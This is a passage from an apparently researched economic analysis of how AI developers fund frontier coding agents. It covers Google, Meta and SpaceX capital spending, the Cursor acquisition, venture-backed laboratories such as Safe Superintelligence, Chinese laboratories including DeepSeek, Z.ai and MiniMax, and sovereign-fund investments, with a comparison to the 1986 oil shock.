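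Coding revenue therefore matters to OpenAI mainly because its next large funding round depends on it. A bad year for Codex would leave the 2027 research budget almost untouched but make the listing harder to sell. It would affect development when the cash reserve ran low, perhaps in 2028 if computing costs rise as planned, or sooner if managers began saving cash in advance. Pejic already regards the industry as a contest between Anthropic and Google. *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026), published by The News International, reports the Financial Times's view that it is too soon to say OpenAI has missed its chance to lead. OpenAI has more than two years of cash at its present rate of spending, which gives it time to improve its finances before it has to accept whatever price investors offer.

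## Google, Meta and SpaceX: agents funded by other businesses

Google, Meta and SpaceX spent $106 billion on chips, buildings and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and their own coding customers paid for very little of it. These companies are the best evidence that developers would build autonomous agents without coding revenue, because their AI laboratories can draw on money from their parent companies. In late 2026, however, only Google's agents were close to the best.

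| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet (Google) | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Advertising, cloud computing, new shares and debt | Advertising | June share sale, Starlink, renting out computers |
| Revenue | $127.6bn | $64.6bn | $14.6bn |
| Operating income | $40.6bn | $13.0bn | $2.8bn |
| Capital spending | $51.4bn | $34.9bn | $19.6bn |
| Capital spending, all of 2026 | $195bn–$205bn | $135bn–$145bn | about $70bn (analysts' estimate) |
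| Coding revenue | Not published | At most $1.5bn | About $0.7bn–$1bn a quarter from Cursor |

Capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years, so these sums are not comparable with the rent Anthropic pays for computing in a quarter. They also include spending on equipment unrelated to agents, such as SpaceX's satellites and the servers used to choose advertisements.

### Google: advertising and cloud profits

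Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns most of its money from advertising. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $96.3 billion for Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, and $30.7 billion for Google Cloud. Services made an operating profit of $39.2 billion, while Cloud's operating profit tripled from a year earlier to $11.1 billion.

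Google does not report coding revenue separately. It counts business payments for its Gemini models as cloud revenue, along with chip rentals and many other services. Even if coding made up a tenth of cloud revenue, it would have covered only 6% of the quarter's capital spending.

In July, Alphabet raised its capital spending forecast for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. About 60% of the money goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networking, according to S&P Global (2026).

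Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, gets only part of this equipment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business, which includes running Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI later estimated that DeepMind itself used 1.6 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic used 1.2 million.

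In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding agents. Google had largely closed the gap by November, when it released Gemini 4 Neon. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, it scored about as well as Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, at roughly half the cost per task.

Advertising and cloud profits can pay for a leading coding agent, and Google's score on the one-dollar test is probably close to 0. But Google might have put less effort into coding agents without Anthropic's example.

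### Meta: a large budget and weaker models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, depends even more on advertising. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that advertisements brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in third-quarter revenue. Everything else Meta sells, including headsets and access to AI models, brought in $1.5 billion, so its coding revenue was at most that much. Its capital spending was about 23 times that amount.

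EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) puts Meta's forecast spending for 2026 at $135 billion to $145 billion, including some lease payments. Part of this money directly supports the advertising business. The systems that choose what people see on Instagram are large neural networks with the same basic design as language models, and they are very good at keeping people on the app. In mid-2025, outside estimates split Meta's AI computing about evenly between these systems and frontier models. Meta then shifted its priorities towards frontier AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very high pay and more computing power.

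Meta would therefore keep buying AI chips even if no business paid for a coding agent. But it might use fewer of them for agents, because better recommendations earn advertising money immediately.

The results so far are weaker than Google's. In Meta (2026), the company's earnings release, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of general ability and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. (The score is for the standard version, and Meta also has a stronger one called Muse Wonder Full.)

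A shortage of computing does not obviously explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory had about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only a sixth less than Anthropic, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Meta may have trailed because it reorganised its research late and because few professional programmers used its models and showed it where the models failed. If the second reason matters, coding customers provide feedback that Meta's advertising profits have not replaced.

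### SpaceX: share sales and rented computers

SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. According to Franco's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, SpaceX listed on the stock market in June and raised $85.7 billion, the most of any company in history.

SpaceX's older businesses earn too little to pay for its AI expansion, so most of the money has to come from outside capital or from the AI business itself. In one quarter, the segment that includes the satellite internet service Starlink had operating income of $2.4 billion (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). AI took $16.4 billion of the company's capital spending in the same quarter (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

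Revenue from the AI business nearly tripled in a quarter, from $2.6 billion to $7.6 billion. Much of it is rent from other developers, including Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic was already paying the full $1.25 billion a month in its original contract, it supplied about half of the $7.6 billion. In that case, Anthropic's coding customers, who probably provide more than half of its revenue, were indirectly helping to pay for Grok.

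The arrangement also takes computers away from SpaceX's own researchers. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 615,000 in total. SpaceX is expanding a second site, Colossus 2, but for now it has chosen to rent computers to a rival rather than give them to its own laboratory. A laboratory inside a larger group still competes with paying customers for machines, and it is in a weaker position if its own products earn little.

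SpaceX's spending is growing faster than its existing cash can support. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts to expect capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. That would bring second-half spending to between $55 billion and $60 billion, so the analysts' estimate of $70 billion for all of 2026 may be too low.

SpaceX looks financially more like OpenAI than like Google. Its capital spending at the fourth-quarter rate would exceed its third-quarter revenue by more than $20 billion. The money from the June listing would cover that gap for about a year, even if the company had no running costs. Analysts expect its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

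Grok is also behind its competitors. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said on November 10 that the upcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. His admission is more credible than his forecast because he had no commercial reason to understate Grok's abilities.

### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor is an AI coding tool from Anysphere, a company founded in San Francisco in 2022. Four days after going public, SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere for about $60 billion, entirely in shares. The price was less than 3% of SpaceX's initial valuation of more than $2 trillion.

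TechRepublic's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor in $60B Stock Deal* cites a Reuters figure of $2.6 billion for Cursor's yearly revenue from business customers. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates Cursor's annualized revenue at $4 billion, up from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. The higher figure may include individual subscribers or come from a later month. SpaceX's $60 billion price was between 15 and 23 times Cursor's yearly revenue, close to the 20 times that investors paid for Anthropic.

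Cursor's revenue would fund little of SpaceX's AI work. At $0.7 billion to $1 billion a quarter, it equals 4% to 6% of the AI segment's capital spending, and Cursor has to pay part of it to the companies whose models it uses. But Cursor's value as a growing business can explain most of SpaceX's price for it. Before the SpaceX deal emerged, Cursor was reportedly exploring a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, so investors with no AI laboratory of their own were considering a price only a sixth below SpaceX's.

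Cursor also has usage data. When a programmer accepts, edits or rejects a suggestion, Cursor can record which code worked in a real project, and an AI developer can train models on these records. Pokee AI, a software vendor, says in *SpaceX buys Cursor maker Anysphere for $60 billion* that SpaceX stressed the value of this data on programmers' behaviour in its listing documents. The Free Press Journal reports that xAI and Cursor had already spent several months jointly training a coding agent called Grok Build.

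The purchase also gave SpaceX access to Cursor's customers, which include many of America's largest companies, according to Techzine. SpaceX planned to offer its own model inside Cursor, and by early December it had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. Cursor needed a model supplier that was not also its main competitor. Anthropic supplied many of the models Cursor used, but Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than Cursor by the end of 2025. If Cursor's users switch from Claude to Grok, SpaceX keeps the fees that Cursor used to pay Anthropic.

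The structure of the deal suggests that SpaceX valued Cursor's distribution more than its data. In April, SpaceX had gained the right either to pay about $10 billion for a partnership or to buy Cursor for $60 billion. A partnership would probably have let the joint training continue. SpaceX paid about $50 billion more to control the product and its customers, although it may also have wanted to stop a rival from buying Cursor. SpaceX's shares had risen 56% since the listing, which made paying in shares more attractive.

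xAI had not managed to build a coding product that programmers wanted with investors' money, but that money allowed SpaceX to buy one, Cursor. Other developers could not all make similar purchases if demand for coding agents disappeared, because Cursor was worth $60 billion only while businesses were paying for them.

### How long the parent companies can keep paying

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations produce minus its capital spending. Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years on the stock market. The figures below combine the capital spending in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) with the earlier free cash flow in Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem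 grows*.

| Alphabet, 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $45.8bn | $35.7bn | $10.1bn |
| Q2 | $39.0bn | $44.9bn | −$5.9bn |
| Q3 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |

Alphabet's profits stayed high because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life. In the third quarter the company recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation while spending $51.4 billion on new equipment, so most of that cost will reduce profits in later years.

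The third-quarter deficit makes Alphabet's position look somewhat worse than it is. Larger inventories, unpaid customer bills, tax payments and similar items used up $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But to meet its forecast, Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. That is more cash than its operations would have produced in the third quarter even without those items.

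The gap could be much larger in 2027. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports expected capital spending of $300 billion for that year. Alphabet's operations produced about $180 billion in the 12 months to September. If that amount did not grow, the company would need about $120 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders.

Alphabet has begun to raise outside capital. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no stock. Alphabet still funds DeepMind, but some of that money now comes from investors.

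Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion in the third quarter. Its operating income fell by 37%, even though advertising revenue grew by 26%, because costs rose by 68%. Part of the increase in costs came from legal settlements, which totaled billions of dollars according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

Shareholders have objected to Alphabet's spending without changing it. Its shares fell about 7% in July, after it raised its spending forecast for the third time that year. They fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on October 28, cutting its market value by more than $280 billion. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors attributed investors' concern to slowing growth in Search, while the analyst Luke Lango thought they were punishing Alphabet for using shareholders' money to build data centres. Alphabet still confirmed its spending forecast.

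The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, so other shareholders have little power to force a spending cut. A lower share price matters mainly when a company needs to sell stock. After an 11% fall, Alphabet would have to issue about 12% more shares to raise the same amount, which is unlikely to stop it. Repeated falls would be harder to ignore, because Alphabet pays its staff partly in shares and now also sells shares to finance equipment.

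### How much cloud growth comes from Anthropic and OpenAI

Advertising still earns most of Alphabet's profit, but Google Cloud provided about four-fifths of the growth in operating income over the year to the third quarter. Google Cloud's customers include Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google does not disclose how much Anthropic and OpenAI pay it, but their total spending allows a rough estimate. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by about $15.6 billion in a year. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Together, that is about $22 billion a quarter. Every 10% of this spending that went to Google would account for about 14% of Google Cloud's growth. This slightly overstates their contribution because they were already paying Google something a year earlier.

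Anthropic's contract requires an average of about $4.1 billion a quarter. Payments at that rate would equal 26% of the growth, although early payments may be lower. OpenAI has also signed with Google but rents computing from several other suppliers. A reasonable estimate is that the two companies together account for 15% to 40% of the growth. They would have had to spend over a third of their total computing budgets at Google to account for more than half, which is unlikely given how much Anthropic pays SpaceX and Amazon.

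Sales of Google's TPU chips make the estimate less certain. Google says these sales contributed meaningfully to cloud growth in the quarter. If a financing company bought some of the chips to lease to Anthropic, Google would record the sale immediately, while Anthropic would record the rent over several years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters.

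Google Cloud's future revenue also depends heavily on Anthropic. At the end of June, Google Cloud's customers had signed contracts for $514 billion of future purchases. If Google included all of the $111.1 billion that Anthropic had promised it as of Anthropic's September draft prospectus, Anthropic would account for 22% of that total.

Alphabet also owns shares in its competitors Anthropic and SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reports that unrealised gains on those stakes made up 69% of Alphabet's $112 billion profit in the second quarter. Its shareholdings lost $8.7 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet cannot spend such gains on chips until it sells the shares, but the gains strengthen its finances and make borrowing easier. If coding customers left Anthropic, Alphabet could lose cloud revenue and some of the value of its investments in the same year.

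### The 1986 oil shock

Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the 1986 fall in oil prices to test whether a parent company's other businesses affect how much it invests in an unrelated one. The study covered 26 American and foreign oil-dependent companies that also owned businesses outside oil. Cheaper oil reduced the cash their oil operations produced and the value of the collateral they could offer lenders, but it gave them no direct reason to think their other businesses had become less profitable.

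If each business could raise money on its own merits, investment in the non-oil businesses should have followed the trend in their industries. Lamont compared these businesses' capital spending with the median in each industry and found that the oil companies had cut it by significantly more. They mainly cut spending in businesses that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

Lamont's explanation has two parts. First, a company invests less when it has less cash and collateral, even if its investment opportunities stay the same. Second, the parts of a company share one cost of finance, so a loss in one part makes financing more expensive for the others. The comparison tests both ideas together, because if either were false, a fall in oil income would not have led the companies to cut non-oil investment.

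Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, a reply from an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, doubted that the companies were short of money. Schnure assumed that a company invests the amount it wants, I*, unless its cash flow, CF, is smaller. If cash was plentiful in 1985 and became the limit in 1986, then

fall in investment = I*₁₉₈₅ − CF₁₉₈₆ < CF₁₉₈₅ − CF₁₉₈₆

because the desired investment in 1985 was less than that year's cash flow. Investment should therefore have fallen by less than cash flow. Only 12 of the 26 companies fit this pattern. Cash flow actually rose at six of them, including DuPont, which still cut its capital spending by $309 million.

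The companies also held more cash and securities than they spent on investment in all of 1986. More than half bought back shares, and 12 sold bonds to the public. Schnure found that only two, Fina and Zapata, were clearly short of money, and noted that Fina's chemical business had cut investment by an ordinary amount.

Schnure's test is too strict in one respect, because it uses each company's total investment, including oil. Cheap oil gave companies good reason to drill less, so total investment could fall by more than cash flow even if a lack of money had caused the cuts in their other businesses. The large cash balances and share buybacks are harder to reconcile with Lamont's explanation. Managers may have spent freely on weak businesses while oil profits were high and become more careful when those profits fell.

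The effect on an AI laboratory would be similar under either explanation, because a parent company that can afford to replace lost profits might still decide to spend less on a subsidised unit. Schnure's evidence weakens the claim that the oil companies had no alternative, but their non-oil investment still differed from that of their industries.

### If advertising or cloud profits fell

Alphabet in 2026 has less spare cash than most of the oil companies in Lamont's sample. Those companies were buying back shares after the price of oil fell, whereas Alphabet has stopped buybacks and is selling stock while its revenue is still growing. Alphabet can still borrow easily, but the cash from its operations no longer covers its investment.

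A 10% fall in revenue would hurt Meta more than Alphabet. Each quarter, Google Services would lose $9.6 billion of revenue and Meta would lose $6.3 billion of advertising revenue. If costs stayed the same, Alphabet's operating income would fall by about 25% and Meta's by nearly half. Before any tax savings, Alphabet's quarterly cash deficit would rise to about $19 billion and Meta's to about $8 billion. Both could probably borrow that much for a year or two, but their shareholders are already uneasy about much smaller deficits.

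The cause of the fall would matter as much as its size. A recession would leave the companies with less cash and no new reason to invest in AI, but if people left Search because they preferred chatbots, Google would also have a stronger reason to improve Gemini. Growth in Search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, although the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. AI is also more important to Google and Meta than the non-oil businesses were to the oil companies, so Google's and Meta's managers would probably protect it for longer.

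Much of the spending would be hard to cancel in any case. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's commitments had reached $1.08 trillion, some of which extend past 2031. In the first year of a downturn, Alphabet could more easily delay new contracts, hire fewer researchers or rent more of its chips to outsiders. Renting out chips would bring in cash but leave less computing power for DeepMind, as SpaceX's deal with Anthropic did for Grok.

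If cloud profits fell, DeepMind's researchers could use some of the machines that cloud customers no longer used, but Alphabet would have less money to buy the next generation of chips. Anthropic's minimum payments would delay the loss of revenue, but only for as long as Anthropic could make them.

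## Developers with little revenue: venture-backed laboratories, Chinese companies and sovereign funds

A laboratory with few customers and no parent company has to persuade investors to pay for nearly all its work. Since 2024, investors have given billions of dollars to several such laboratories, mostly because of who founded them. By late 2026, none had released a model that matched the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

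### Laboratories funded on their founders' reputation

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a developer with little revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024, and it has no plans to sell anything soon. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, found that Safe Superintelligence had released no model, product or paper by November 14, 2026, after 29 months of work.

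Estimates of how much it has raised differ. It announced a first round of $1 billion in September 2024, and The Decoder describes a later one of $2 billion. The Chinese technology site 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026. These amounts add up to $8 billion, which matches FutureSearch's figure. But the article also cites PitchBook's count of $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would bring the total to $12 billion.

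Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised $2 billion that year at a valuation of $12 billion. The company sells Tinker, a service for customising models. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory admitted Inkling was not the best model available. A successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed on November 6, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026).

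Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, began with autonomous coding agents but then switched to open-weight models for businesses, so venture money did not keep it working on agents. Open Source For You's *Reflection AI Secures $2B To Challenge OpenAI, Anthropic, And DeepSeek* describes the company's $2 billion round of October 2025, which raised its valuation to 15 times what it had been seven months earlier. The company released its first model, Beam, a year after that round.

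Ineffable Intelligence is the London laboratory of David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It reportedly raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing.

| | Money raised | Valuation | Products | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $8bn–$12bn | $32bn (July 2026) | None | Plans a tenfold increase by mid-2027 |
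| Thinking Machines | $2bn, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | $12bn in 2025; seeking $40bn | Tinker, Inkling models | At least 1 gigawatt, starting in early 2027 |
| Reflection AI | At least $2.1bn | $8bn in 2025; later talks at $20bn–$25bn | Beam | $150m a month, rented from SpaceX |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | $5.1bn | None at launch | A large Google Cloud cluster |

These four laboratories are known to have raised between $13 billion and $17 billion in total. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on development compute in the first half of 2026, a rate of $13 billion a year. At that rate, the four laboratories' combined funding would pay for 12 to 16 months of Anthropic's experiments and training, with nothing left for salaries. Safe Superintelligence's funding alone would cover seven to 11 months, and Ineffable's would cover one.

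Computing contracts use up the money quickly. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion. Its $2 billion round would cover 13 months of payments. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection was committed to paying only about $900 million. It could end the contract if it failed to raise more money, but it would then lose the machines it needs for its next model.

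Thinking Machines has a larger gap to fill. In September, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported a planned round of $5 billion to $6 billion, a figure the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had given its own investors. At Amodei's price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would rent the promised gigawatt for four to seven months. The round was still in preparation in early November. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко) adds that a third of the team had left, some for Meta. Losing researchers is particularly serious for this company because its investors are paying mainly for its people.

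### Nvidia's part in the funding

Much of this money comes from Nvidia. It put $800 million into Reflection, equal to 40% of Reflection's October 2025 round. If the reports are right, Nvidia also supplied 42% to 63% of everything Safe Superintelligence has raised and would supply about half of the next Thinking Machines round.

As Amazon does with Anthropic, Nvidia gets some of its investment back as sales. Suppose Safe Superintelligence spent $5 billion of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia's gross margin on them was 70%. The systems would cost Nvidia $1.5 billion to make, so if it had chips to spare, it would in effect pay that much for a $5 billion stake. If other customers would have bought the same chips for cash, the stake would cost Nvidia the full $5 billion.

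Nvidia also had better information than most investors. It says it invested after "obtaining rare access" to Safe Superintelligence's research (Nvidia, 2026), whereas earlier backers had seen little of it, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. An expert investor who can examine a laboratory's research partly closes the information gap that Fazzari and colleagues blamed for the cost of outside money, so evidence other than revenue can also attract capital. However, few investors have Nvidia's expertise, and Nvidia, which sells chips, benefits from finding that research is ready for more of them.

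Other investors are still willing to fund new laboratories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the laboratory, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 in a round led by two venture firms. It hopes to train models with much less data and computing. That same month, investors were reducing their commitments to OpenAI, which had $50 billion of annual revenue. The contrast is understandable, because a $1 billion round needs only a few willing investors, and a laboratory worth $6 billion could grow 20-fold in value and still be worth less than Anthropic.

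Safe Superintelligence's investors may be less patient. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One investor said a model would appear within days, but none had appeared by mid-November. The company can probably ignore the pressure for a while because it has just over 50 employees and spends little on salaries compared with other frontier developers. Most of its costs will come from the computing it is now adding.

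### Three laboratories that bigger companies absorbed in 2024

Investors had made similar bets before. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) reports that nine of 14 leading start-ups from early 2024 had stalled. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, lost most of their substance, or had their team hired by a larger company.

Inflection AI had money and computing power but almost no revenue, and no clear plan to get it. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and several billionaires, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. Its chatbot, Pi, was free. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the roughly 70 staff, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection's investors are unlikely to have run out of patience, since they had put in most of their money only nine months earlier.

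Adept was building agents that could operate ordinary office software, which makes it the closest of the three to today's agent developers. It raised about $415 million, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team in June 2024. Adept said that if it had continued to build its own general models, it would have had to focus much of its attention on fundraising. It lacked the money to buy enough computing and had too few customers to cover the shortfall.

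About 20 million people a month used Character.AI to talk to invented characters, but few of them paid. In August 2024 Google hired the company's founders and some of its researchers in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI then stopped training frontier models, which its interim chief executive said had become too expensive for a start-up to finance. The company needed more revenue from its existing users. It is again hard to blame impatient investors, since they earned a good profit on the deal.

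Adept, with funding equal to about 8% of a leader's yearly development compute, was in a similar position to Ineffable today. Inflection's $1.5 billion came to about 30%, well above Reflection's known 16%. Safe Superintelligence, at 62% to 92%, is much better funded than any of the three were. (The 2024 percentages use OpenAI's spending and the 2026 ones use Anthropic's.)

In these cases, research continued after the money ran out, but parent companies replaced venture capitalists as funders and set the terms. Amazon's new team released an agent for web browsers in 2025, and Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini. In October, FutureSearch estimated about a 25% chance that a larger company would also absorb Reflection's team.

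### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, started the laboratory in 2023. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for its own research, before American export rules stopped their sale to China. Liang said in a 2023 interview that venture funds wanted products quickly and a way to sell their shares, which did not suit a laboratory that put research first. High-Flyer therefore funded the laboratory itself, without requiring quick returns.

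A hedge fund's earnings limit the size of the laboratory it can support. High-Flyer managed about $8 billion in early 2025. If it earned 20% in a year and kept a fifth of the gain, it would collect $320 million. Even if High-Flyer spent all of that on DeepSeek, it would equal about 2.5% of Anthropic's 2026 spending on development compute.

That was still enough to train strong models. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, which many readers mistook for the cost of the whole project. If the final run took the same share of development compute as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, V3's development compute cost between $25 million and $58 million. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

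S&P Global says that China now subsidises DeepSeek to help it win users abroad, but gives no amount. Trading profits originally funded the laboratory, much as advertising funds Google's AI work, but on a smaller scale.

### Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax are more useful for this comparison because they had to publish their accounts to list in Hong Kong in January 2026. The ratios below come from Epoch AI's figures for the two companies and for Anthropic.

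| | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development compute per dollar of revenue | $6.78 | $2.68 | $0.91 |
| Serving compute per dollar of revenue | $0.33 | $0.72 | $0.60 |
| Expenses covered by revenue | 9% | 17% | 46% |

Anthropic's prospectus later gave its coverage as 36%. Z.ai's serving cost is probably low because it often installs models on customers' own machines, so customers pay for the hardware. Its development figure is also somewhat too low because, as Denain and Wu explain, it mainly counts payments to outside computing providers and leaves out equipment that Z.ai owns.

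Customers contributed very little to research at either company. After paying for the compute used to serve customers, Z.ai had $18 million left from six months of sales and MiniMax had $15 million left from nine months. Losing all its customers would have cost Z.ai the equivalent of about 6% of its expenses, and MiniMax about 5%. Investors were already paying for almost everything, so losing the cash from coding sales could not by itself have constrained either company's research.

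The listings raised roughly $560 million for Z.ai and $620 million for MiniMax. At the rate each company was losing money in 2025, the money would last Z.ai about a year and MiniMax about 21 months. Sales have grown since. The companies reported 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan (about $100 million) for Z.ai and $79 million for MiniMax. Z.ai's revenue was nearly three times as high in the second half of the year as in the first. The two companies' combined revenue was 4% of Anthropic's.

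Programmers became more important to Z.ai during this period. In 2025 it began selling a cheap coding subscription that works inside several tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Investors who bought shares in January 2026 could therefore already see some demand for its coding models, and must have been judging more than the research.

The Chinese state has supported Z.ai mostly through city governments. In March 2025, investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu led or made investments totalling about 1.8 billion yuan, or $250 million. That equals 80% of Z.ai's expenses for the first half of the year. Cities often want a company to open offices and hire locally, so they may accept a lower return than a venture fund would. MiniMax relied more on private backers, including the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent.

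Even with these budgets, the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading American models in late 2026, including as agents. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*, describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the target for Reflection's Beam. Reflection was paying $1.8 billion a year for computing. Z.ai had spent $216 million on development compute in the year to June 2025, but it probably spent much more on GLM-5.2, which it trained later.

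### Does learning from the leaders make research cheaper?

A developer that follows others can save money because the leaders have already found which ideas work. It can read their papers, study how their models behave, or train its own model on those models' answers (distillation). Denain and Wu reason that such a developer should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its development compute.

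Their shares imply that for each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on experiments and other development work, Z.ai spent $7.10 and MiniMax spent $3.40. If a developer with nobody to copy needs OpenAI's ratio, MiniMax saved 64% of the cost of this development work and Z.ai saved 24%.

These savings are uncertain, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Excluding the final training of its video model, Hailuo, lowers MiniMax's share for final runs to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. This overcorrects, because Denain and Wu cannot also exclude the experiments behind Hailuo. A company may also run few experiments because it has little money, so a high share for final runs does not necessarily mean that it learned from others.

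Distillation itself costs little. If each of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accused MiniMax of drawing from Claude contained 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) at $15 per million, they would have cost about $10 million, or 7% of MiniMax's yearly development compute. The evidence that Z.ai distilled Claude is weaker. Denain and Wu mention a finding by the testing company Andon Labs that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often calls itself Claude, but the model could have picked that up from text on the web.

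Anthropic also said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with MiniMax and had reasons to present the case strongly, but the detail is consistent with MiniMax depending partly on the leader's latest release for its progress. Such a developer would slow down if the leaders did, or if they stopped selling access to their best models. Access can end suddenly. Axios reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had shut off its most powerful models after the American government threatened to block access for foreign nationals.

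Chinese laboratories depend only partly on research done elsewhere, because they also invent methods. DeepSeek published ways to train and run large models more cheaply and a detailed account of how it taught a model to reason, and developers elsewhere have used them. But a follower's low budget does not show that the whole industry could reach the same point as cheaply, because others paid for some of the experiments.

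### Which developers sovereign funds have backed

Sovereign funds have enough money to be significant investors even in the leading developers. Most of their investments in frontier developers came after 2023, and the size of each fund's stake is usually secret.

| Fund | Developers and rounds | Share, where known |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, from October 2024; xAI, December 2024 and January 2026; Anthropic, February 2026 | Co-led Anthropic's $30bn round |
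| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI, December 2024 and January 2026; Anthropic, September 2025 and February 2026 | Not published |
| Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, through its company Humain | xAI, January 2026 | $3bn of $20bn |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic, September 2025 and February 2026; Reflection, October 2025 | Led Anthropic's $30bn round with Coatue |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not published |

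Some share purchases gave the developer no money. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's fund Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money went to FTX's creditors, although a willing buyer for existing shares makes new ones easier to sell.

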